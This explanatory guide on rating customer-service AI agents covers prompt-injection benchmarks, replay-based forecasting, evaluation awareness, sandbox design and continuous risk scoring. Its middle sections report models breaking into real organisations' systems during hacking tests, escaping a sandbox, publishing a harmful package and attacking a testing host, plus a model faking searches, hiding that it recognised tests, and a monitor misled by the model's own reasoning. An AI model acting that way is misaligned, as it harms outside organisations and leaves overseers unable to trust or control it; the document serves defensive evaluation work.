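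*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds on ordinary tasks in an existing simulator of food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. It inserts attacks at five points: the user's message, outside content such as product descriptions, the agent's memory, the results that tools return, and the agent's governing instructions. It has 50 tasks for each point in each of the three settings, or 750 in total. Attacks succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on the agent.

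Those averages combine attackers with very different access. A stranger who emails the shop, for example, cannot change the agent's instructions. In the delivery tasks, attacks through the user's message succeeded 20.3% of the time on average, and attacks through outside content 11.1%. After Zheng and colleagues added the relevant safety rules to the agent's instructions, those rates fell to 4.6% and 4.4%, but attacks through tool results still succeeded 45.3% of the time.

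The high rate for tool results matters for simulators because, if agents trust whatever a tool returns, a simulated tool that returns something wrong by accident may steer the agent much as a forged result would. Zheng and colleagues say that the risks their benchmark can capture depend on how complete and realistic its simulator is.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Generated scenarios can't tell an evaluator how often each situation comes up. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from conversations that really happened. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

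1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real use and compare.

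The shop could do something similar before changing models by replaying last month's emails up to the point where the agent had to act.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The main study left out conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. An agent like the shop's would normally run through the API, so the main results come from a different kind of use.

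The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test could not show a change. When the smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. A developer can't know beforehand which changes will be large, so the figures for all 27 cases are a better guide to how accurate a new forecast will be.

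The simulation did less well at predicting the rate itself. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. It came closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). It did better on behaviours that changed a lot, coming closer for 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

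Williams and colleagues handled the forecasts carefully, but they were not strictly pre-release predictions. The team registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, then improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. They also corrected two errors after seeing the results, and both corrections reduced the simulation's advantage.

The simulation's worst prediction was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

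The method did better at finding the behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later check showed that an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

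The stranger's hidden text creates a similar problem in the shop example. If only a few of last month's emails contained an attack, replaying them will provide plenty of evidence about mistakes with late parcels but very little about theft. The evaluator has to plant attacks in some of the emails, report the results for those emails separately, and weight them as in stratified sampling.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This suggests that old public conversations are better than none, at least for ordinary chat.

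### How much of the error came from the test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the test environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate of a behaviour when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2's period of use, and *r*(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

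*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The left side is the total error. In the first bracket, the model and the environment stay the same and only the conversations change. In the second, the model and the period of use stay the same, so the bracket mostly measures the difference between the test environment and the real one.

Suppose the shop's new model fails on 2 emails in 1,000 when it replays the old model's emails, on 3 in 1,000 when it replays its own, and on 12 in 1,000 in real use. The first bracket is 2/3 and the second is 1/4, so the forecast was one-sixth of the real rate, mostly because of the environment. The two errors can also partly cancel out, so a forecast may look accurate even when both parts are wrong.

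In OpenAI's data, the test environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated test responses with different software from what serves real users, and say they have since fixed this.

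The full calculation is possible only after release, because it requires the new model's real conversations. But the shop can check its environment earlier by replaying the current model on emails it has already handled. If the replays show far fewer bad refunds than the payment records do, the evaluator should fix the environment before using it to test a new model.

The choice of conversations still matters, because the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's instructions during those weeks may partly explain this. Williams and colleagues concluded that the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts.

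### Making imitated tools more realistic

Replaying a chat requires only the text, but replaying an agent's work also requires whatever its tools would have returned, and a new model may call tools that the old one never called. Williams and colleagues tested agent replay separately on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, including only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code.

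GPT-5.4 imitated the tools, with four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any error;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

Another GPT-5.4 model then saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, which is about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own past sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

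This is encouraging for agents, but it doesn't yet show that such a simulation can forecast what a new model will do. A result can look realistic and still be wrong, as when a simulated payment service confirms a refund that the real one would have rejected. The judge was also the same model as the simulator, so it may miss the same errors. And the original session is less useful when the new model takes different actions, which is when the simulator most needs guidance.

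For the shop, a mix of methods would work best. The agent could look up orders in a copy of the database, and the simulator could use past refund confirmations as examples. An ordinary program should enforce the refund cap, because a fixed limit is easy to code and a language model may not apply it every time.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also notice that its environment is unrealistic and recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves differently as a result, the test can be misleading even when every tool returns the right answer.

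Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The copy labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

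They also checked how often GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly stated that it was being tested. This happened in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in conventional alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as its developer intends, and in 0.018% of cases in real use. For replayed conversations, every measure of this awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the figure for real use. Starting a test from real messages therefore removes many of the clues that it is a test.

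Counting how often a model mentions a test can understate how often it recognises one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The absence of any mention of testing in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. UK AISI's later *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in its pre-release tests.

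A model that thinks it is in a test can behave worse than it otherwise would, although people usually worry that it will behave better. Anthropic found this in September 2026 when it tested several models on a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake. An unconvincing environment might therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

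Evaluators disagree about how much such behaviour should count. Anthropic considers it less worrying if the environment was recognisably simulated, because the model was then right to think nobody would be hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating it as important evidence of misalignment anyway. In their experiments at AISI, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

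The second view is safer for a rating, because an agent that excuses a harmful act by calling the situation a test could make the same mistake with a real customer. The evaluator should count the failure and state how many failing runs contained such reasoning. If most did, the test is worth repeating in a more convincing environment. The simulated shop could use real emails with the names changed, keep order numbers consistent between tools, and avoid addresses such as "test@example.com".

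Evidence from real use helps for the same reason. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. But METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### When a test reaches real systems

A model may also mistake a real system for part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, and said a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

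All four happened during hacking exercises built by the security company Irregular. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network, and their instructions said they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company knew it was open.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

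In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable to believe their instructions. After investigating further, it had concluded by September that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

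Both explanations can be true, but the operational one is more useful to someone building a test. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the checks Anthropic now asks organisations to make when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Most of the checks correspond to something that went wrong.

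| What went wrong | Check that Anthropic now asks for |
|---|---|
| The test machines had internet access that nobody knew about | Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation |
| The instructions said that there was no internet access | Phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet"), not as descriptions |
| The instructions did not say which systems the model could attack, and one fictional company shared its name with a real website | List the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt |
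| In some runs, the model could not reach its intended target and looked elsewhere | Confirm beforehand that the task has a solution |
| Nobody stopped the runs, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours | Monitor each run live, and end it if the model leaves the permitted area |

The wording of the limits matters because a false description of the network gives the model a reason to dismiss what it sees. A limit worded as an order still applies if the evaluator is wrong about the network.

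Impossible tasks cause trouble elsewhere too. AISI describes a hacking test that it had accidentally made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert, though nothing leaked. A broken test is more dangerous than a working one because a model that can't finish a task honestly may look for a way around it.

A live monitor is only useful if the model's own explanations can't mislead it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

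Closing the known connections may not be enough against a capable model. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lorica calls this a configuration problem too, because the network isolation was weaker than the testers assumed. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model try to escape the sandbox before the evaluation starts, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

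Some tests need internet access, so they can't be fully isolated. In another incident in July, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. No harm resulted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

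Ready-made environments still need to be checked, because one vendor's mistake can affect several of its customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes breaches at three AI companies that involved the same test vendor, and treats them as a supply-chain problem.

The shop's test is much less dangerous than a hacking exercise, but it can go wrong in the same way. Someone might copy the agent's settings into the sandbox and leave the live payment key in place, or test the email tool with real customers' addresses. Before the first run, the evaluator should replace every live key, send all outgoing mail to a mailbox the shop controls, and issue one small refund by hand to confirm that no money leaves the real account.

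The opposite mistake is to use a substitute whose settings differ from the live ones. This harms nobody but spoils the result, as the setup error in the Zero Energy range partly did. Comparing the test environment with the inventory line by line should catch any differences. The evaluator can then request a $51 refund in the test version of set-up B and check that the payment service rejects it.

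## Turning the results into a rating and keeping it current

After the tests, the evaluator should have three figures for each configuration: the share of deployments that run it, the rate at which attacks on it succeed, and the loss from a successful attack. Whoever asked for the tests usually wants a single grade. The same results can make the shop's agent look cheap to insure or unfit to release, depending on how the evaluator combines the figures.

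### Expected loss

The expected loss is the average cost of an attack across all deployments:

*E* = Σ *s_c* × *f_c* × *ℓ_c*

For each configuration *c*, *s_c* is the share of deployments that use it, *f_c* is the failure rate (the share of attacks that get past both the model and its safeguards) and *ℓ_c* is the loss when an attack succeeds. The figures below are invented, and the shares differ from those in the sampling example. All configurations have the same failure rate, so they differ only in share and loss.

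| | Share | Failure rate | Loss if an attack succeeds | Average cost of an attack on such a shop | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up A | 70% | 10% | $100 | $10 | $7 |
| Set-up B | 27% | 10% | $2,000 | $200 | $54 |
| Set-up C | 3% | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| All | 100% | | | | **$3,061** |

Set-up C accounts for 98% of the expected loss, although only 3% of shops run it.

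The formula assumes that attackers pick shops at random. If they could recognise set-up C and attacked those shops ten times as often as the others, the expected loss per attack would be about $23,700. The loss in set-up C is also the hardest figure to estimate, because the evaluator has to put a price on customers' addresses. Setting that loss at $100,000 would give a total of $361, and setting it at $10 million would give $30,061.

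An average also doesn't show whether losses come one at a time or all at once. An attacker who finds wording that works can send it to every customer of the same vendor in one afternoon. That leaves the expected loss per attack unchanged, but it could ruin a vendor that has promised to cover its customers' losses.

### The reasonable worst case

This rating leaves out the shares and reports only the result for the worst plausible configuration. In the example, that is set-up C, where a successful attack costs $1,000,000 and the average attack costs $100,000. The evaluator doesn't need to know how many shops run C, but does have to show that a shop could plausibly run it. That is easy here because 3% of customers already do.

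### One grade per stratum

A conditional rating grades each type of set-up separately, so a shop can look up the grade for its own settings. Suppose the evaluator tried 30 independent attacks on each type of set-up, and three succeeded against each. The 95% confidence interval for the true attack success rate is then 2.1% to 26.5% for each type. On an invented scale, an average cost per attack below $100 is Low, from $100 to $10,000 is Medium, and anything higher is High.

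| | Average cost of an attack | Cost at the top of the range | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up A | $10 | $27 | Low |
| Set-up B | $200 | $530 | Medium |
| Set-up C | $100,000 | $265,000 | High |

The grades here use the top of the range, so an agent that has had little testing tends to get a worse grade. This gives its vendor a reason to pay for more tests.

### Three changes to set-up C

The three ratings respond differently when something about set-up C changes.

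| Situation | Expected loss per attack | Reasonable worst case | Grades for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $3,061 | $1,000,000 | Low, Medium, High |
| C's share is unknown, but between 1% and 10% | $1,062 to $10,057 | $1,000,000 | Low, Medium, High |
| The vendor's contract forbids C, and every shop running it moves to B | $67 | $2,000 | Low, Medium, none needed for C |
| The contract forbids C, but one in ten of those shops ignores it | $366 | $1,000,000 | Low, Medium, High |
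| The vendor removes C's export plugin | $211 | $50,000 | Low, Medium, High |

If nobody knows C's share, the vendor can't honestly publish a single expected loss. It can instead give the expected loss as about $63 plus roughly $1,000 for each percentage point of customers who run C. A survey may not narrow the estimate much. If the vendor questions 100 randomly chosen customers and finds none running C, the share could still be as high as about 3%, so the expected loss could be from $63 to about $3,000.

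A contract can reduce the expected loss only if shops follow it. In the fourth row, 0.3% of shops still run C, and they account for 82% of the total. The contract may decide who pays for the damage, but the customers' addresses are still lost. A vendor that wants credit for forbidding C should prevent the software from starting in that configuration, or check shops' settings and report how many break the rule.

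Removing the plugin prevents most of the loss without relying on anyone's good behaviour. The last row assumes that the remaining loss in C is $50,000, mostly from uncapped refunds, and that the failure rate stays at 10%. The $50,000 also has to cover slower leaks, because the agent can still look up customer records one at a time and email them.

C is still High after this change because its failure rate could be as high as 26.5%, which would make the average attack cost $13,250. If the evaluator ran 100 attacks and ten succeeded, the upper limit would fall to 17.6%, or $8,800 per attack, and C would become Medium.

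### Averages and worst cases

The usual objection to an average is that it hides catastrophes. In the example, the average of $3,061 is far above the expected cost for the 97% of shops that run A or B and far below it for the 3% that run C.

Scores that combine several features can hide extremes in the same way. Dutta and Moharir calculate an agent's risk score from its autonomy, its most powerful tool, the sensitivity of its data, its outside connections, its memory and weaknesses in its governance. Many of their 13 agents had powerful tools, but only one scored High and none scored Critical. The other 12 fell in the two middle bands, where a buyer would have trouble telling them apart.

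Supporters of averages reply that worst-case ratings make every capable agent look equally risky. Almost any agent that can send email and use a payment key could empty an account in some plausible set-up. If they all get the top grade, a buyer learns nothing by comparing their grades, and an operator who tightens the settings doesn't get a better one. AIVSS scores have this problem, since they cluster in the Critical band.

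Reporting the failure rate in the worst configuration along with the loss helps distinguish agents with the same worst-case loss. Suppose two agents could each lose $1,000,000 in set-up C, but attacks succeed 0.1% of the time against one and 40% of the time against the other. The average loss per attack is $1,000 for the first agent and $400,000 for the second, so their ratings differ.

How much that difference matters depends on how many times an attacker can try. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the more resistant agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once, and the other is practically certain to. If attempts are easy to make and nobody notices them, the size of the loss matters more than the failure rate, and the worst-case view is more accurate. The failure rate deserves more weight when, for example, a shop blocks a sender after the first suspicious email.

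A conditional rating avoids both objections, and an evaluator can calculate the other two ratings from it by adding the shares. But it takes more space and is useless to a shop that doesn't know its own settings. A salesperson may also quote only the row for set-up A. If there is room for only one grade, the evaluator should give the one for the reasonable worst case and name the set-up next to it.

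### Choosing a rating for the decision

A developer releasing a model should use the reasonable worst case, or the more permissive assumptions used in dangerous-capability evaluations, because it doesn't know what share of future operators will use a set-up like C. A developer that only offers the model through its own servers can withdraw it later, so it has somewhat more reason to consider the expected loss.

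To approve one deployment, the shop needs only its own row of the conditional rating. It should also compare the possible loss with what it can afford. A shop with $300,000 in the bank can't survive a $1,000,000 loss, so its owner shouldn't base the budget on the average loss of $100,000 per attack.

The expected loss is best for ranking fixes, because it measures how much each one saves across all customers.

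| Fix | Saving per attack if the vendor does it first | Saving if the export plugin is already gone |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the export plugin from C | $2,850 | |
| Halve the failure rate in every set-up | $1,531 | $106 |
| Halve the loss in B with a daily refund limit | $27 | $27 |

The vendor should recalculate after each fix. A more resistant model saves a lot while the export plugin is in place, but only about a fifteenth as much once the plugin is removed. The vendor then has to divide each saving by the cost of the fix, and removing a plugin is usually cheaper than changing models.

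### A model rating statement

A rating is easier to check if the evaluator publishes it as a short statement with a fixed set of parts. The table shows such a statement for the invented agent, and its last column lists who can best supply each part. A shop that builds its own agent also supplies the vendor's parts.

| Part | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Customer-service agent, with exact versions of the model, harness and plugins. Tested in November 2026 | Developer for the model, vendor for the rest |
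| Configurations | A: drafts only, no refunds. B: sends replies, refunds up to $50. C: sends replies, uncapped refunds, export of all customer records. Full inventories attached | Vendor for the tools, operator for credentials and limits |
| Assumptions | A stranger can email the shop but can't log in. Filters and the model's training to refuse are in place. The employee in A reads every draft. Nobody watches for repeated attacks | Evaluator, after asking the operator |
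| Test environment | Copy of the order database with invented customers. Test account at the payment company with the same cap as the live one | Evaluator |
| Result per stratum | Three of 30 attacks succeeded in each. A Low, B Medium, C High | Evaluator for the failure rate, operator for the loss |
| Uncertainty | Failure rate between 2.1% and 26.5%. The loss in C could be wrong by a factor of ten. Not known whether the harness keeps notes between emails | Evaluator |
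| Conditions that void the rating | A new plugin or plugin version, wider permissions, a different model version, new instructions, a change to approvals or refund limits, or three months since the test | Evaluator writes them, operator watches for them |

Evaluators are most likely to leave out the list of conditions, which the shop needs most. Without it, the owner may keep relying on a Low grade for set-up A long after the employee has stopped reading the drafts. The three-month limit is a judgement call. It makes sure somebody looks at the rating again even if nobody notices a change.

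### What developers and operators each have to do

The developer and the operator both have to contribute to the statement. The developer can test the model against far more attacks than a shop could, and only the developer knows when it changes the model. It should give each version a fixed name, announce updates in advance, and publish attack results with the settings used. The operator knows which credentials the agent holds, how its staff treat approval requests, and how much harm a leak would do.

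Some information is unavailable to both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. The deploying organisation has less control in each successive group. The shop's own agent belongs to the first group, but a customer's agent that writes to it belongs to the last. Nobody can give the evaluator an inventory of every customer's agent, so their behaviour has to appear in the statement as an assumption.

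The EU's AI Act uses different names for these roles. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. The shop is a deployer, its vendor is a system provider, and the developer is a model provider.

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. For models that pose "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, measures to reduce the risks, adequate cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. These duties help with the top row of the statement, but they don't require a developer to test the shop's combination of tools and limits.

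Most of the Act's duties for deployers are in Article 26 and apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. These duties take effect later than the rules for models. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Answering customers and paying refunds is not normally a high-risk use, so the Act doesn't require the shop to have a rating. But if the shop started using the same agent to screen job applicants, Article 25 could make the shop the provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties.

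### When to rate the agent again

Dutta and Moharir use the term "agentic authority drift" for changes in what a deployed agent can do or is permitted to do. They point out that this can happen while the model, the code and the list of software components stay the same, for example when someone adds a tool that can write data, extends a credential, turns on memory or loosens an approval rule.

The evaluator recorded the share, failure rate and loss separately, so after a change it's often enough to update one of them instead of repeating all the tests.

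| Change | What it can affect | Minimum to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New plugin | Possible actions, failure rate and loss | Update the inventory, check how the plugin combines with other tools, and test the new set-up |
| Wider permission or credential | Loss, and sometimes possible actions | Estimate the loss again, and test if the agent can now do something new |
| Looser approval rule | Failure rate | Test again, or move the deployment to another stratum |
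| Model update or new instructions | Failure rate in every stratum | Rerun all the attacks |
| Changed default in a downstream system | Loss | Check the setting on the live system, and estimate the loss again |
| Different mix of customers | Share | Recalculate the expected loss only |

A comparison program can catch many of these changes if someone runs it before each new version goes live. It works best when the record contains a hash of the instructions and of each tool's description. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and the code changes if anyone edits the text. To find changes that nobody recorded, the operator should also regularly compare the inventory with the running system.

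A changed default in a downstream system is the easiest change to miss, because it happens in another company's software and leaves the agent's own files the same. If the payment company raised its standard cap from $50 to $500, the shop's records would still show set-up B. The shop can detect the change by repeating the $51 refund test each month on the live system, using an order it placed itself. If the refund goes through, the rating for B no longer applies.

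### Plugins that turned hostile after installation

A plugin can also change without anyone at the shop deciding to change it. On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace for the code editor Cursor carried a malicious version (2.1.313) of the Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* stated that Anthropic had not made this version and that it had affected at most 5,000 users.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026), the version was available for about 11 hours. It collected details about the user's machine and tried to add the attackers' own key for SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. It also tried to keep a connection to the attackers open, using scripts that retried about once a minute.

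Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user, so a hostile version can immediately reach whatever the genuine one could. The harm still depended on settings. Cursor's account suggests that the remote login would work only if the user had started the editor with administrator rights, which Cursor considered highly unusual. A rating of the genuine extension would not have covered any of this, even though the hostile version had the same name and publisher on the marketplace.

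TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had also cloned agent skills and later added code to steal credentials. A review on the day of installation could therefore have found nothing wrong. The security company Zenity Labs found one family of such skills with 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims may be much smaller, because some people download a skill more than once and others may have downloaded it before attackers added the malicious code.

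Re-rating does not protect against a plugin that is malicious from the start. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes plugin servers disguised as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, they launched malware before the agent called any tools, so a test that examined only tool calls would have missed the attack. The operator has to check a plugin's publisher and files before running it.

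For plugins already in use, the operator can turn off automatic updates and treat each new version as a new plugin. *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that version 2.1.314 replaced the malicious Claude Code extension, so waiting two days before installing updates would have avoided it. Waiting also delays security fixes. A reasonable compromise is a short delay for ordinary updates, with an exception for urgent fixes from a publisher the operator has verified. This won't protect against malicious code that stays unnoticed for weeks.

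### Continuous risk scoring

An operator could have software reassess an agent while it works, without waiting for the next review. Microsoft announced tools for this on 19 October 2026. According to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026), they combine signals from logins, data, devices, networks and running software to estimate the risk of what an agent is trying to do at that moment. Other agents, which Microsoft calls Guardian Agents, supervise the work and intervene as the risk rises.

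A company might respond in steps, first blocking an agent from changing anything, then requiring a person to approve important actions, and finally shutting it down. *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that people still set the policies and approval limits. For the shop, the first step would bring set-up C close to A while the score stayed high.

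Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) cites a report that the tools were in private preview in October, with wider availability planned for a Microsoft conference in November. One of the two ways to get them was a subscription at $99 per user per month, which is expensive for a small organization.

Microsoft already had a simpler system. Microsoft's documentation, which predates the October announcement, describes software that learns an agent's normal activity and then looks for deviations. It lists six kinds of warning:

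- access to resources that the agent doesn't usually use;
- a sudden rise in the number of logins;
- failed attempts to reach something the agent has no permission for;
- a login on behalf of a user whose own account looks suspicious;
- activity that matches a known pattern of attack;
- an administrator's confirmation that someone has compromised the agent.

All six work "offline", which means that the warning comes after the activity and not in time to block it.

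Little is known about how accurate these scores are. Neither the documentation nor Lagonsin's account of the October tools gives figures for how often false alarms occur or how many attacks the system misses. Microsoft states in separate guidance that blocking risky agents leaves legitimate ones unaffected. However, the documentation describes a button that administrators can use to mark false alarms, which implies that the system sometimes flags legitimate agents, and blocking would affect those agents too.

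Even a fairly accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because compromised agents are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, an attacker controls one of them, and the system catches 90% of compromised agents while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 11 agents, and about ten of them would not be compromised. If every flagged agent lost its ability to make changes, the company would interrupt those ten agents for a 90% chance of stopping the compromised one. That may be worthwhile for agents with access to bank accounts, but not for ones that book meeting rooms.

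The levels in Microsoft's existing system also differ from the grades in a rating statement, because they reflect the strength of the evidence that an agent has been compromised, not the size of the possible loss. According to AdminDroid, which publishes guides to Microsoft's software, Low means minor deviations from an agent's usual behaviour, and Medium means suspicious activity without enough evidence to confirm a compromise. An agent in set-up C that has behaved normally all year would have no warning against it, even though a single email could cost the shop $1,000,000.

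The stranger's hidden text might not trigger any of the six warnings, because the agent would be using its own login, its usual tools and permissions it had been granted. A first use of the export function might count as unfamiliar access, but the file could have left the shop before the warning appeared. A newly installed plugin wouldn't affect the score until the agent used it. Continuous scoring can limit the damage from an attack that takes hours or days, and it may reveal drift that nobody recorded. The shop still has to rate its agent again whenever the settings change.
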